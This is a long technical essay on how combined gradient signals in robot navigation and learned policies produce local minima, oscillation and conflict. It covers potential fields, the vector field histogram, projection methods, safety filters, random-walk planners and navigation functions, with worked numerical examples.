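# Local minima, oscillation and conflict when several gradient signals steer one policy

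## Steering signals, potentials and the places where they act

A policy is the rule or model that maps what a system observes to what it does. For example, a mobile robot's policy turns sensor readings into a velocity, and a chatbot's policy turns a conversation into a reply. Designers usually want a policy to meet several aims at once, such as reaching a loading dock and not running into anyone on the way. One widespread method gives each aim a numerical score and steers by the gradients of the scores. A score's gradient is a vector that points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so each aim contributes a steering signal, a vector that indicates which way to move.

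When steering signals disagree, their combination can stop short of the goal, oscillate, or sacrifice one aim to another, even if each signal works well alone. Robot engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s, with signals simple enough to check by hand. Learned policies now combine signals using much the same algebra, but the signals no longer act only on a robot's position.

### A robot, a goal and an obstacle

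In the early 1980s most engineers treated collision avoidance as a planning problem. A slow, high-level program computed a safe path, and a fast, low-level controller followed it. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, moved avoidance into the fast controller. The robot arm moves through an artificial field of forces in which the goal attracts it and every obstacle repels it. A first version by Khatib and Le Maitre dates from 1978. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, credit the idea of imaginary forces to both Andrews and Hogan in 1983 and Khatib in 1985. By 1986 the method ran on a PUMA 560 industrial arm, with a control loop repeating 225 times a second, and the arm avoided moving obstacles it tracked by camera.

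The forces come from potentials. A potential is a scalar function whose downhill direction serves as a steering signal, so low values are the preferred ones. Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, write Khatib's two potentials for a point robot at position $x$ as

$$U_{\text{task}}(x)=\tfrac12 K_a\|x-x_{\text{goal}}\|^2,\qquad U_{\text{safe}}(x)=\tfrac12 K_r\Big(\frac1{\rho(x)}-\frac1{\rho_0}\Big)^2 \text{ if } \rho(x)\le\rho_0,\ \text{else } 0.$$

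Here $\rho(x)$ is the distance from the robot to the edge of a keep-out zone around the obstacle, $\rho_0$ is the range beyond which the obstacle has no effect, and $K_a$ and $K_r$ set the strengths. The task potential is a bowl with its bottom at the goal. The safety potential is a wall that rises to infinity at the edge of the zone. Their downhill directions are

$$g_{\text{task}}=K_a(x_{\text{goal}}-x),\qquad g_{\text{safe}}=\frac{K_r}{\rho^2}\Big(\frac1\rho-\frac1{\rho_0}\Big)n,$$

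where $n$ is the unit vector pointing from the obstacle to the robot, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is zero out of range. The robot moves with velocity $g_{\text{task}}+g_{\text{safe}}$. (Khatib's own controller treats the vectors as forces on a mass and adds damping. Setting velocity equal to force is a simplification that Singletary and colleagues make, and most of the theory makes it too.)

Hellström (2011), in *Robot Navigation with Potential Fields*, compares the result to a ball rolling through a landscape, with the goal in a valley and the obstacles as steep rocks. The comparison leaves out the ball's inertia. It also wrongly suggests that the robot can see the whole landscape, when the controller computes only the vectors at the robot's current position.

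For example, suppose a round keep-out zone of radius 0.5 is centred at (0, 0), the goal is at (3, 0), and the robot is on the x-axis to the left of the zone, with $K_a=K_r=\rho_0=1$. At (−2, 0) the robot is out of the obstacle's range and moves right at speed 5. At (−1, 0) the pull has strength 4. The distance to the zone is now 0.5, so the push has strength $\frac{1}{0.25}(2-1)=4$ in the opposite direction. The robot stops there, four units short of its goal, although both signals work as designed.

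A point like this, where the combined signal is zero, is an equilibrium. This one is a saddle point, which attracts the robot along the line but repels it to either side, so a robot that starts slightly off the line goes around the obstacle and reaches the goal. A local minimum is worse because it attracts the robot from every nearby starting point, even though a better point exists elsewhere. Khatib acknowledged that cluttered surroundings can produce local minima and leave the robot in a stable position short of the goal.

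From here on, losses, energies and potentials are quantities to lower, and $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the negative gradients of the two signals' potentials, so each points in the direction its signal pushes. Papers on training often write $g$ for the gradient of the loss, which points the opposite way. Flipping both signs leaves the inner product of the two signals unchanged, so they conflict in the same cases under either convention.

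### Three things a signal can move

In the example, the signals act at run time on the robot's physical state. They can also act on an action that another controller has proposed, before the robot carries it out. The action does not have to be a movement. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes an imagined dialogue in which a filter changes an assistant's proposed answer so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl. A mobile robot is stuck when it stands still or hovers around one spot away from the goal. Sensing again does not help if nothing in the scene has changed, because the same position yields the same two vectors.

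Signals can also act earlier, while a generative policy is still generating the action. Such a policy starts with random numbers and refines them in steps, as an image generator does. The policy in *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) takes camera images and a noisy sequence of robot actions, predicts the noise in the sequence, subtracts part of the prediction, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. The network learns to predict the noise from demonstrated actions with known noise added. Each refinement is, in effect, a noisy gradient step $x'=x-\gamma\nabla E(x)$, where $\gamma$ is the step size and the energy $E$ is low where demonstrated actions are common. In the real-robot experiments, ten refinements took about 0.1 seconds.

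Flow matching gets from noise to action along a smoother path. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, which joins a noise sample $X_0$ to a training example $X_1$ by the straight line $X_t=(1-t)X_0+tX_1$. The network takes a point on the line and the time $t$ as input and learns to predict the velocity $X_1-X_0$. Many such lines pass near any given point, so the network learns their average velocity there. To generate a new sample, the program draws fresh noise and follows the learned velocity field from $t=0$ to $t=1$. Diffusion models fit the same scheme, with a particular choice of path between noise and data.

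Because the sample moves in small steps, a designer can add another signal to each of them without retraining anything. Song, Le and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGuide*, do so for vision-language-action models, large networks that take images and a written instruction and produce a chunk, a short sequence of robot commands. Their update for a half-finished chunk $A$ is

$$A\leftarrow A+\delta\big(v_\theta(A,o)-\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(\nabla_A \mathcal L,\alpha)\big),$$

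where $v_\theta$ is the pretrained velocity field, $o$ the observation, $\delta$ the step size, $\mathcal L$ an added energy and $\lambda$ the guidance weight, the number that multiplies a signal before it joins the others. The clipping keeps very large gradients from upsetting the process. The energies would have looked familiar in 1986. For a target, $\mathcal L$ grows with the squared distance from it; for an obstacle, $\mathcal L$ is minus the logarithm of the distance to its surface. Song and colleagues evaluate these energies on the path through space that the finished chunk would produce, then use the chain rule to turn the result into a change in the chunk. *TraceFlow* (2026) takes its attraction and repulsion from experience instead, drawing the unfinished chunk toward successful actions and away from failed ones.

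A sampler with a fixed number of steps always returns a chunk, so if it gets stuck, it returns a bad one. Such a chunk has settled where the signals balance and may, for instance, leave the gripper stopped in front of the obstacle. Song and colleagues write that their guidance fields "may exhibit local minima" and rely on the variety of the pretrained policy's samples to compensate. The robot observes the scene again after each chunk, so it stalls physically only if successive chunks make no progress.

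The remaining place where steering signals act is the policy's parameters, the numbers $\theta$ that training adjusts. Here the potentials are losses, $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$, and a single step can change the policy's behaviour in every situation. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, which means their inner product is negative.

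Training is stuck when the parameters stop changing. The finished policy can still act freely, and may act badly. For example, a robot whose training stalled before it learned to avoid people will keep moving. If the objectives compete, training has to end at a Pareto stationary point, where no small step improves every objective at once. Stopping there is a failure only if the point is a poor one.

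### Four ways to combine two signals

The simplest rule is the weighted sum,

$$d=w_{\text{task}}\,g_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{safe}}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

In training, this amounts to scalarization, which replaces several losses with one weighted total. Hellström notes that the designer can fix the weights in advance or let another mechanism set them while the robot runs. In the example above, doubling the weight on the push moves the stopping point back by less than a tenth of a unit but does not remove it.

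Projection deletes the part of one signal that opposes the other. If $g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}<0$, it replaces the task signal by

$$g_{\text{task}}'=g_{\text{task}}-\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

Suppose $g_{\text{task}}=(2,0)$ and $g_{\text{safe}}=(-1,1)$. Their plain sum, (1, 1), is perpendicular to the safety signal, so to first order it makes no progress on safety. PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, projects each signal against the original version of the other, which gives (1, 1) for the task and (0, 1) for safety, and then adds the results. The total, (1, 2), makes progress on both aims. But when the signals point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero, so PCGrad would halt the robot on the line at (−1.5, 0), where the push begins, half a unit earlier than the plain sum does.

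A safety filter takes the task action as given and changes it as little as possible to satisfy a safety condition. It needs a barrier function $h$, which is non-negative exactly on the safe states (and is thus an exception to the sign convention, since high values are good). For a robot that controls its velocity $u$ directly, the program that Singletary and colleagues use is

$$\min_u\|u-g_{\text{task}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot u\ge-\alpha h,$$

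with $\alpha>0$. The condition allows $h$ to fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give a solution in closed form for a more general class of systems, and for this robot it reduces to

$$u=g_{\text{task}}+\max\!\Big(0,\,-\frac{\nabla h\cdot g_{\text{task}}+\alpha h}{\|\nabla h\|^2}\Big)\nabla h.$$

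Far from danger, the correction is zero. On the boundary, where $h=0$, the formula is the projection formula with $\nabla h$ in place of $g_{\text{safe}}$. With $h=\rho$ and $\alpha=1$, the robot at (−1, 0), where the plain sum stopped it, keeps moving, but the filter cuts its speed from 4 to 0.5. It then creeps toward the edge of the keep-out zone and stalls there, because the filter creates a new stopping point.

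A multiplier is a penalty weight that adjusts itself:

$$d=g_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,g_{\text{safe}},\qquad \dot\lambda=\eta\,(U_{\text{safe}}-b),\qquad \lambda\ge0.$$

The designer chooses a budget $b$ for the safety potential and a rate $\eta$. While the potential exceeds its budget, $\lambda$ rises and safety counts for more, and when the potential drops below budget, $\lambda$ falls. The designer doesn't have to guess the right weight, but this adds a second changing quantity, which can lag behind the first.

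The four rules all use a weighted combination of gradients but set the weights differently. *DeepMTL2R* (2026), a software library for training ranking models on several objectives, writes the typical update of both scalarization and gradient-manipulation methods as a weighted combination of the task gradients. The filter also fits this form, with $\nabla h$ as its safety signal. Scalarization uses constant weights. Projection computes them from the angle between the signals, the filter from the distance to a violation, and the multiplier from the history of past violations.

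### Why fixed weights matter

With constant weights the combined signal is itself the downhill direction of one potential, $U=w_{\text{task}}U_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{safe}}U_{\text{safe}}$, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Let $z$ be whatever is moving, and let it move with velocity $\dot z=-\nabla U(z)$. Then

$$\frac{dU}{dt}=\nabla U\cdot\dot z=-\|\nabla U\|^2\le0,$$

so $U$ falls all the time except at an equilibrium. A cycle would have to return to its starting point and therefore to its starting value of $U$, which is impossible. Two fixed potentials in a fixed scene can trap a robot, but in continuous time they cannot send it round in circles. The restriction to continuous time is a serious one. Finite steps, inertia and delays all fall outside the argument, and the robot with which Koren and Borenstein worked did oscillate. So does guided generation, because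 the learned velocity field changes as the refinement proceeds and need not be a gradient in the first place.

Projection breaks the argument even in continuous time. In front of a round obstacle, a constant pull to the right, $g_{\text{task}}=(1,0)$, conflicts with a push straight away from the obstacle's centre. Projecting the pull leaves only its component along circles around the centre. Summed along a quarter circle of radius $r$, from directly in front of the obstacle to directly beside it, the projected signal totals $r$. Moving inward or outward adds nothing. A closed loop that follows the arc of radius 2 and returns along the arc of radius 1, with radial segments joining them, therefore gives $2-1=1$. A gradient gives zero around every closed loop, so the projected signal is not the gradient of any potential.

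*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) reaches the same conclusion about a rule that uses a second gradient only where it agrees with the first. Its counterexample is weaker than it looks, because its loss has a sudden jump and a plain sum of the gradients fails the same test on that loss. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) raises a related difficulty with PCGrad, that it has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general.

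This removes the guarantee that projected updates cannot cycle, but it doesn't prove that they do. Multipliers give more definite grounds for concern, because they set up something like a game in which the policy lowers a total while the multiplier raises it. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) gives an example in which two players each follow their own gradient, and the signals on their variables $x$ and $y$ are $y$ and $-x-x^3$. The quantity $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac14x^4+\tfrac12y^2$ stays constant as they move, so the pair travels around a closed curve indefinitely.

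## How two sound signals add up to a local minimum

With fixed weights, a robot can come to rest only at an equilibrium of the combined potential $U$, and the second derivative of $U$ there shows whether the robot is trapped. If the derivative is positive in every direction, the point is a minimum, and only a local one if $U$ is lower elsewhere. If the derivative is negative in some direction, the point is a saddle.

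A robot can also stop short of its goal for reasons other than a local minimum. At a displaced optimum, it has reached the lowest point of $U$, but an obstacle's repulsion at the goal has shifted that point to one side. Or there may be no collision-free path to the goal, in which case no way of combining the signals would help. A controller that computes only the gradient at its current position gets a zero vector in each of these cases, so it cannot tell them apart.

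### One obstacle

Put the goal at the origin with potential $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$, so that the pull on the robot is as strong as its distance from the goal. Centre a round obstacle at (2, 0) and give it any potential $\varphi(d)$ that falls with the distance $d$ from its centre. A robot that comes in along the x-axis from the right stops behind the obstacle, where the push $-\varphi'(d)$ equals the pull $2+d$. The sideways curvature there is

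$$\frac{\partial^2U}{\partial y^2}=1+\frac{\varphi'(d)}{d}=1-\frac{2+d}{d}=-\frac{2}{d}.$$

This is negative for every choice of $\varphi$, so the stopping point is always a saddle. For example, with $\varphi=3/d$ the robot stops at (3, 0), where the pull and the push both have strength 3. If it drifts up by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the pull gains a downward component of $\varepsilon$ and the push gains an upward component of $3\varepsilon$, because the obstacle's centre is a third as far away as the goal and so the direction to it turns three times as fast. The upward component is larger, so the robot keeps moving up and goes around the obstacle.

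The result depends on the obstacle being round. For other shapes, let $D$ be the distance from the robot to the goal and $R$ the radius of curvature of the obstacle's contour line (a line of equal potential) at the robot. When the goal is directly behind the obstacle, the sideways curvature is $1-D/R$. A long flat wall has an infinite $R$, so the curvature is 1 and the robot is in a true minimum. In a U-shaped dead end, the contours bend the other way, so the curvature is greater than 1 and the robot is harder to dislodge.

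### Two obstacles and a gap

A trap does not need a wall. Replace the single obstacle with two small ones at (2, 1) and (2, −1), each with potential $c$ divided by the distance to it. The number $c$ plays the part of the safety weight. On the x-axis the two sideways pushes cancel, and the combined signal along the axis is

$$F(x)=-x+\frac{2c\,(x-2)}{\big((x-2)^2+1\big)^{3/2}}.$$

A robot starts at (5, 0) with $c=3$. $F$ is negative all the way to the gap, so the robot keeps moving left. It slows to a speed of 0.33 near $x=2.6$, then passes between the obstacles, which now push it from behind. It comes to rest at $x\approx-0.685$, a little beyond the goal.

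With $c=5$ the same robot stops at $x\approx3.18$, on the wrong side of the gap. The second derivative of $U$ there is 3.02 along the axis and 1.67 across it. Both are positive, so this is a true minimum and a nudge does not help. A robot that drifts up gets closer to the upper obstacle, which pushes it back down. The potential has these equilibria at $c=5$:

| Point | $U$ | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| (3.18, 0) | 11.52 | local minimum |
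| (3.27, 1.27) and (3.27, −1.27) | 11.93 | saddle points, on the ways around the outside |
| (2.25, 0) | 12.23 | saddle point, in the gap |
| (−0.97, 0) | 3.66 | lowest point, displaced from the goal |

To escape the local minimum, the robot has to climb about 0.40 units of potential if it goes around the outside, or 0.71 if it goes through the gap. A controller that only moves downhill will take neither route.

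The gap closes at $c\approx3.44$. Every robot on the axis gets through below that value, but above it, robots that start far enough to the right do not. So if a designer sees the robot pass too close to the obstacles at $c=3$ and raises the safety weight by 15 percent, the robot never arrives. Tests with a single round obstacle would not reveal this problem, because a larger weight there only moves the saddle farther back.

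Narrow passages are still the standard example of the failure. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists both U-shaped traps and narrow corridors, where the pushes from opposite walls can cancel the pull toward the goal. Pritamani (2026), in *Frontier Voltage Boost Laplacian Path Planning*, also finds that potential fields are particularly prone to local minima on maps with narrow passages.

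### Stopping beside the goal

The resting points at −0.685 and −0.97 are displaced optima. Neither is a local minimum in the sense used here, because no better point of $U$ exists. The controller has reached the optimum of the sum, but that optimum is in the wrong place, and the error grows with the safety weight.

The usual fix is to change the potential near the goal. Choi's (1993) Stanford thesis on office robots, *Contingency-Tolerant Robot Motion Planning and Control*, treats this case separately from traps. It limits the range of each obstacle's push to less than the distance between the obstacle and the goal. In the example, both obstacles are 2.24 units from the goal, so a push with a range of 2 would not reach it. An obstacle right beside the goal needs a very short range, and Choi lets the range shrink toward zero as the robot approaches.

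Ge and Cui (2000), in *New potential functions for mobile robot path planning*, make the obstacle's push depend on the robot's distance from the goal as well as from the obstacle. If the obstacle's potential is multiplied by the squared distance to the goal, for example, both potentials are zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, so the goal is the lowest point of the sum. The sum can still have other low points, because a robot deep inside a dead end would have to move away from the goal to get out, and the new potential does not drive it to do so.

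When a goal is truly unreachable, the robot should instead stop and report failure. To do that correctly, it needs evidence that every route is closed, which no local gradient provides.

### Dead ends and doorways on a real robot

Koren and Borenstein listed four drawbacks of potential fields after extensive work with CARMEL, a 125-kilogram mobile robot at the University of Michigan. Two are forms of oscillation. The other two are getting trapped, typically in a U-shaped dead end, and failing to pass between obstacles that leave the robot enough room.

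The robot CARMEL recorded obstacles on a grid of 10-centimetre cells. Every cell that probably held an obstacle pushed the robot with a force that fell with the square of the distance, and the goal pulled it with a constant force. In front of a doorway, the pushes from the two door posts added up to a force pointing straight back from the opening. The robot either moved closer or turned away, depending on the strength of the goal's pull. Borenstein and Koren (1991), in *The Vector Field Histogram*, report that the robot performed well as long as obstacles stood at least 1.8 metres apart. With less clearance, it sometimes failed to go through a doorway, although it was only 0.8 metres across.

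A smaller safety weight would have let the robot through some of those doorways, but the weight also had a lower limit. Koren and Borenstein had already set the ratio of push to pull near the smallest usable value, at which CARMEL barely avoided a box about 40 centimetres wide when driving straight at it at full speed. A weight large enough to steer the robot around a small box may be too large to let it through a doorway.

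Borenstein and Koren traced the problem to the addition. The controller summed the pushes from a window of up to 1,089 cells into a single vector, which discarded the information that there was an opening between two clusters of cells. Their replacement, the vector field histogram, keeps that information for one more step. It divides the surroundings into 72 sectors of 5 degrees and computes how densely obstacles fill each one. Among the runs of sectors below a density threshold, it picks the one closest to the direction of the goal and steers toward its middle. A doorway appears as a narrow run of free sectors, so the robot drives through the centre of the doorway. With the new method, CARMEL crossed a field of thin poles about 1.4 metres apart at an average of 0.58 metres per second. The gaps could not have been much narrower, because the sensors could not detect anything closer than 0.27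 metres, which put the theoretical minimum width of a passage at 1.34 metres.

A robot steered by the histogram can still drive into a dead end. It then tends to go around in circles or cycle between several traps, because it keeps moving where an ideal gradient follower would stop. It enters the dead end because the far wall of the U is still out of sensor range, whereas a doorway blocks it because information the sensors have already supplied is thrown away. A better way to combine the signals can therefore get the robot through the doorway, but getting out of the dead end takes something from outside the local scene.

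### Random walks

The simplest addition is a "jiggle", which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes as a small random change in the robot's position. Almost any jiggle will move the robot off a saddle point, but to escape a local minimum, the jiggle has to move it past the rim of the basin.

Barraquand and Latombe (1989), in *Robot Motion Planning*, built a planner on this idea. It computes a path before the robot moves, searching over configurations, which are lists of numbers that fix the position of every part of the robot. The planner starts at the initial configuration and goes downhill until it reaches a minimum. From there it takes several random walks of random length and goes downhill again from the end of each one. It keeps only the new minima that are lower than the old one and repeats this from the best of them. If no walk from a minimum leads to a lower one, the planner marks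 that minimum as a dead end and returns to another. The minima, joined by walks and descents, form a growing graph. When the graph reaches the goal, the planner smooths the path, which is otherwise too jagged to use.

After $t$ random steps of size $\Delta$, a walker has typically moved about $\Delta\sqrt t$ in any one direction, because many of its steps cancel. It therefore needs about $(A/\Delta)^2$ steps to leave a basin of radius $A$. In the two-obstacle example, the outer saddle points lie 1.27 units to the side of the trap, so reaching them takes about 160 steps of size 0.1 or 16,000 steps of size 0.01.

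The basin's radius is unknown during planning, so Barraquand and Latombe assume only that the basin is no wider than the robot's workspace. They draw the length of each walk at random, with an average set by that bound. If neighbouring grid points are a fraction $\delta$ of the workspace's width apart, the average is $1/\delta^2$ steps, or about 65,000 on a grid with 256 points to a side.

This worked surprisingly well for robots with many joints. Barraquand and Latombe planned motions for a ten-joint arm with about $10^{20}$ configurations on their grid, and solved every problem they tried within a few minutes on a 1989 workstation. Their explanation is that extra joints enlarge the search but also increase the number of solutions, so a random search has many chances to succeed. For a bar that could only slide and turn, random walks took about ten times as long as a systematic search. According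 to *Probabilistic Roadmaps for Robot Path Planning*, planners use potentials with false minima because potentials without them take a lot of computation when a robot has many joints. *A Random Sampling Scheme for Path Planning* describes how the random-walk planner was later used to animate human and robot characters whose configurations had 78 dimensions.

The guarantee is weak, however. If a path exists on the grid, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the running time grows without limit. Barraquand and Latombe point out that a random walk with no potential has the same property. The guarantee also doesn't cover unreachable goals, so if a planner has found no path after an hour, the goal may be unreachable or the planner may just need more time.

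LaValle (2020), in *Randomized Potential Fields*, also objects that the planner's settings had to be adjusted for each problem. The planner switches between descending, walking at random and going back to an earlier point, and each switch has its own settings, such as a limit of 20 walks before it goes back. Most people eventually dropped the method for newer ones.

Unlike a controller that uses only the local gradient, the planner needs a model of the scene, so that it can test configurations the robot has never visited, and a memory of the minima it has found. It can also abandon a bad walk without moving the robot, whereas a physical robot without a map would have to drive every wrong turn and then drive back.

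### Filling the trap

Another approach changes the landscape so that the trap is no longer low. Park, Lee and Son (2005), in *Real-Time Path Planning in Unknown Environments Using a Virtual Hill*, do this for a robot with no map. The robot first has to notice that it is stuck, and for this it compares its current position with its position a fixed time ago. If the two are closer together than a small threshold, the controller switches off the pull toward the goal and replaces it with the potential

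$$U_{\text{extra}}=-k_1\psi+k_2\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle point and $\psi$ is the length of obstacle outline that the robot has passed since it got stuck. The first term falls as the robot moves along the wall, so it drives the robot onward. The second keeps the robot from wandering away from the wall.

Let $n$ be the unit vector from the nearest obstacle point to the robot and $e$ the unit vector along the wall. Within range $\rho_0$ of the obstacle, the total signal is

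$$k_1e+\Big[\frac{K_r}{\rho^2}\Big(\frac1\rho-\frac1{\rho_0}\Big)-2k_2\rho\Big]n.$$

When the bracket is zero, the robot travels at a steady distance from the wall. The total is still never zero, because the part along the wall always has strength $k_1$ and nothing cancels it. Park and colleagues conclude that the hill creates no new local minimum. They choose the direction of travel once, at the start, by checking which side of the nearest obstacle point the goal is on.

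The proof assumes a smooth outline and a single nearest point, and it shows only that the robot keeps moving, not that it reaches the goal. In a closed courtyard with the goal outside, the same force would drive the robot along the wall indefinitely unless a separate rule stopped it. The argument that fixed potentials cannot send a robot in circles does not apply here, because $\psi$ depends on where the robot has been as well as where it is.

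In the experiments, the robot could detect obstacles up to 1.5 metres away. It got stuck in a closed aisle when it used the ordinary field, but with the virtual hill it escaped the same aisle and reached the goal. It also reached the goal in three other layouts. Park and colleagues set the parameters by trial and error, so the experiments show that suitable values exist for those layouts, but not how much the values would have to change for a new one.

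The method supplements the local gradient with a memory of the robot's earlier position and the stretch of wall it has already passed. *GO-Flock* (2025) objects that a method of this kind can make overall progress slow, because the robot must get stuck, recognise the situation and then adjust its potential.

If the robot has a map, local minima can be filled before it sets out. *The Bulldozer Technique* (2025) divides the map into blocks and identifies those that are local minima. In one example, it gives the block at the bottom of a U-shaped trap a potential of 1,000 and the surrounding blocks inside the U gradually smaller values, which turns the trap into a ramp that leads out. The robot then goes downhill as usual without getting stuck, but this works only because the map shows the whole trap in advance.

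### Calling a planner

Koren and Borenstein also tried rules of thumb for getting out of traps. The rules could free the robot, but the paths tended to be poor, so they instead used a global planner, a program that searches the whole map for a route, whenever the local method stopped making progress. In Borenstein and Koren's histogram method, a path monitor records whether the robot turned left or right when an obstacle blocked the direct way, and it holds the robot to that side until the robot faces the goal again. If the histogram has no free sector within 180 degrees on that side, the monitor reports a trap. The robot then slows down or stops while the planner computes a new route from the grid built up so far, and the local method steers the robot to intermediate points along that route.

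Choi extended the idea to an office robot whose map shows the walls but not the chairs. A planner first lays out a channel, a chain of box-shaped regions that leads to the goal and is clear of known obstacles. Inside the channel, the robot follows a potential field that has no local minima until unexpected obstacles add repulsive forces.

Choi found no general way to recognise such a minimum before the robot reaches it. The test for being stuck first raises an alert when the robot suddenly changes direction, for example by more than 90 degrees, because a robot near a minimum jitters around it instead of stopping cleanly. If the robot has then hardly moved after a set waiting time, it counts as trapped. Mistakes do little harm because the first remedy is quick.

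That remedy is a search of the current region of the channel on a grid that contains all the obstacle points detected so far. The simplest version, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls the wavefront planner, gives the goal cell the number 0, its free neighbours 1, their unnumbered free neighbours 2 and so on. Every numbered cell except the goal then has a neighbour with a lower number, so repeatedly moving to a lower-numbered neighbour always leads to the goal. A cell that never receives a number has no route to the goal, so the search distinguishes a trap from an unreachable goal, at least on the grid.

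Choi's system turns the resulting path into a valley in the potential and adds the valley to the other potentials. The robot therefore tends to follow the path but can still swerve if the sensors detect a new obstacle on it. If the search finds no path, the system searches several regions together or has the planner lay out a new channel. If no other channel exists, it reports failure.

This can take a while when a large obstacle blocks a corridor. The sensors detect only part of the obstacle at first, so the robot escapes one minimum after another until it has detected enough of the obstacle for the search to fail. Choi notes that where blocked corridors are common, calling the channel planner at the first sign of a trap could be faster.

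Of all these methods, a global planner needs the most information, and that information can be wrong. Choi argues that the system can always find a route or correctly report that there is none, provided that the map is accurate, obstacles stand still and the sensors are perfect. In a simulation with one arrangement of obstacles, the robot still reached its goal when errors in measured distance were as large as 30 percent of the sensors' range. At 40 percent, false readings added nonexistent obstacles to the map. These created a local minimum and blocked the passage that the search needed to get out of it, so the robot failed to reach a goal that was actually reachable.

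Robots in unfamiliar buildings face the same difficulty, because they must escape traps they have only partly seen. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (2026) generates intermediate goals for a robot in unknown surroundings, much as CARMEL's planner did from its grid.

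## What navigation functions guarantee, and at what price

Choi's robot used its map to escape a local minimum. A designer with a complete map can also use it beforehand, to build a potential whose only local minimum is the goal. Koditschek (1987), in *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions*, argued that such potentials exist for a flat, bounded room with any arrangement of fixed obstacles. Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, then found a formula that works for any number of round obstacles. They named these potentials navigation functions.

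### Four conditions

Let the free space be the part of the room that no obstacle occupies, and suppose it is connected. A navigation function $\varphi$ gives each point of the free space a number from 0 to 1 and meets four conditions:

1. It is smooth.
2. It has exactly one minimum, at the goal.
3. At every equilibrium, the matrix of second derivatives has no zero eigenvalue.
4. It equals 1 on the outer wall and on the edge of every obstacle, and is less than 1 everywhere else.

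Smoothness gives the robot a well-defined gradient everywhere, so the controller can be a single formula. The second condition rules out traps. The third rules out plateaus, where a controller could not choose a direction, and ensures that the paths leading into the other equilibria cover no area. The fourth prevents collisions, because a robot that moves downhill never increases $\varphi$ and so cannot reach an edge if it starts below 1.

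For a robot with mass, the equal height of all the edges also matters. In *Autonomous Mobile Robots Controlled by Navigation Functions*, Koditschek (1989) describes a robot on a short track, with the goal at 0, one wall at 1 and the other much closer, at $-\epsilon$. A spring-like potential pulls the robot toward the goal. If the robot's velocity equals the pull, it slows down as it approaches the goal and never overshoots. A heavy robot with weak damping, released near the far wall, swings past the goal and hits the near wall. This cannot happen if the potential has the same height at both walls, because a robot released at rest has less energy than it needs to reach either wall, and damping only removes energy. The height is also finite, whereas Khatib's potential rises to infinity at an obstacle and requires forces that no motor can supply.

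### The formula for round obstacles

Let $d$ be the distance to the goal. For an obstacle with centre $x_i$ and radius $r_i$, let $\beta_i=\|x-x_i\|^2-r_i^2$, which is zero on the obstacle's edge and positive outside it. For a round room of radius $r_0$ centred at the origin, let $\beta_0=r_0^2-\|x\|^2$. With $\beta$ as the product of all these functions, the potential is

$$\varphi=\frac{d^2}{\big(d^{2k}+\beta\big)^{1/k}}.$$

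At the goal, $d=0$, so $\varphi=0$. On any edge, $\beta=0$ and the fraction equals 1. Rimon and Koditschek proved that the remaining conditions hold for every $k$ above a threshold that depends on the room.

The reason is easier to see after taking a logarithm. Apart from the goal itself, $\varphi$ has the same equilibria, of the same kinds, as

$$V=2k\ln d-\sum_i\ln\beta_i,$$

because each of the two functions rises exactly where the other does. At an equilibrium the goal's pull, $2k/d$, has to equal the combined push, $\|\nabla\beta\|/\beta$. The push is large only close to an edge. A large enough $k$ therefore makes the pull win everywhere else, and the only equilibria left are in thin bands around the obstacles.

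Suppose the robot is in such a band, behind an obstacle, at distance $s$ from the obstacle's centre and $D$ from the goal. Since the pull and the push nearly cancel there, the sideways curvature of $V$ is about

$$\frac{2k}{D}\Big(\frac1D-\frac1s\Big)$$

plus a contribution from the other obstacles that does not grow with $k$. The obstacle's centre is closer than the goal, so $s<D$ and the expression is negative. For large $k$ it outweighs the contribution from the other obstacles, and the equilibrium is a saddle point. This is the earlier calculation for a single round obstacle, with $k$ now large enough to make the other obstacles irrelevant.

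The pair of obstacles at (2, 1) and (2, −1) shows the effect. Give each a radius of 0.5 and put them in a room of radius 6, with the goal at the centre. With $k=3$ there is a local minimum at about (3.47, 0), in front of the gap. With $k=4$ it is gone, and the only equilibria besides the goal are two saddle points near (3.17, 1.03) and (3.17, −1.03), one behind each obstacle. The same holds for every larger $k$. (There happens to be no trap at $k=2$ either, because the robot then goes around both obstacles as if they were one. The theorem promises that every $k$ above the threshold works, not that every $k$ below it fails.)

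### Other shapes

Few obstacles are round, but a designer can use a smooth, invertible map $h$ from the real room to a model room where the obstacles are round. Let $\varphi$ be a navigation function for the model. By the chain rule, the gradient of $\varphi(h(x))$ is $\nabla\varphi$ multiplied by an invertible matrix, so it is zero only at points that $h$ sends to equilibria of the model. Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, prove that $\varphi(h(x))$ is a navigation function for the real room.

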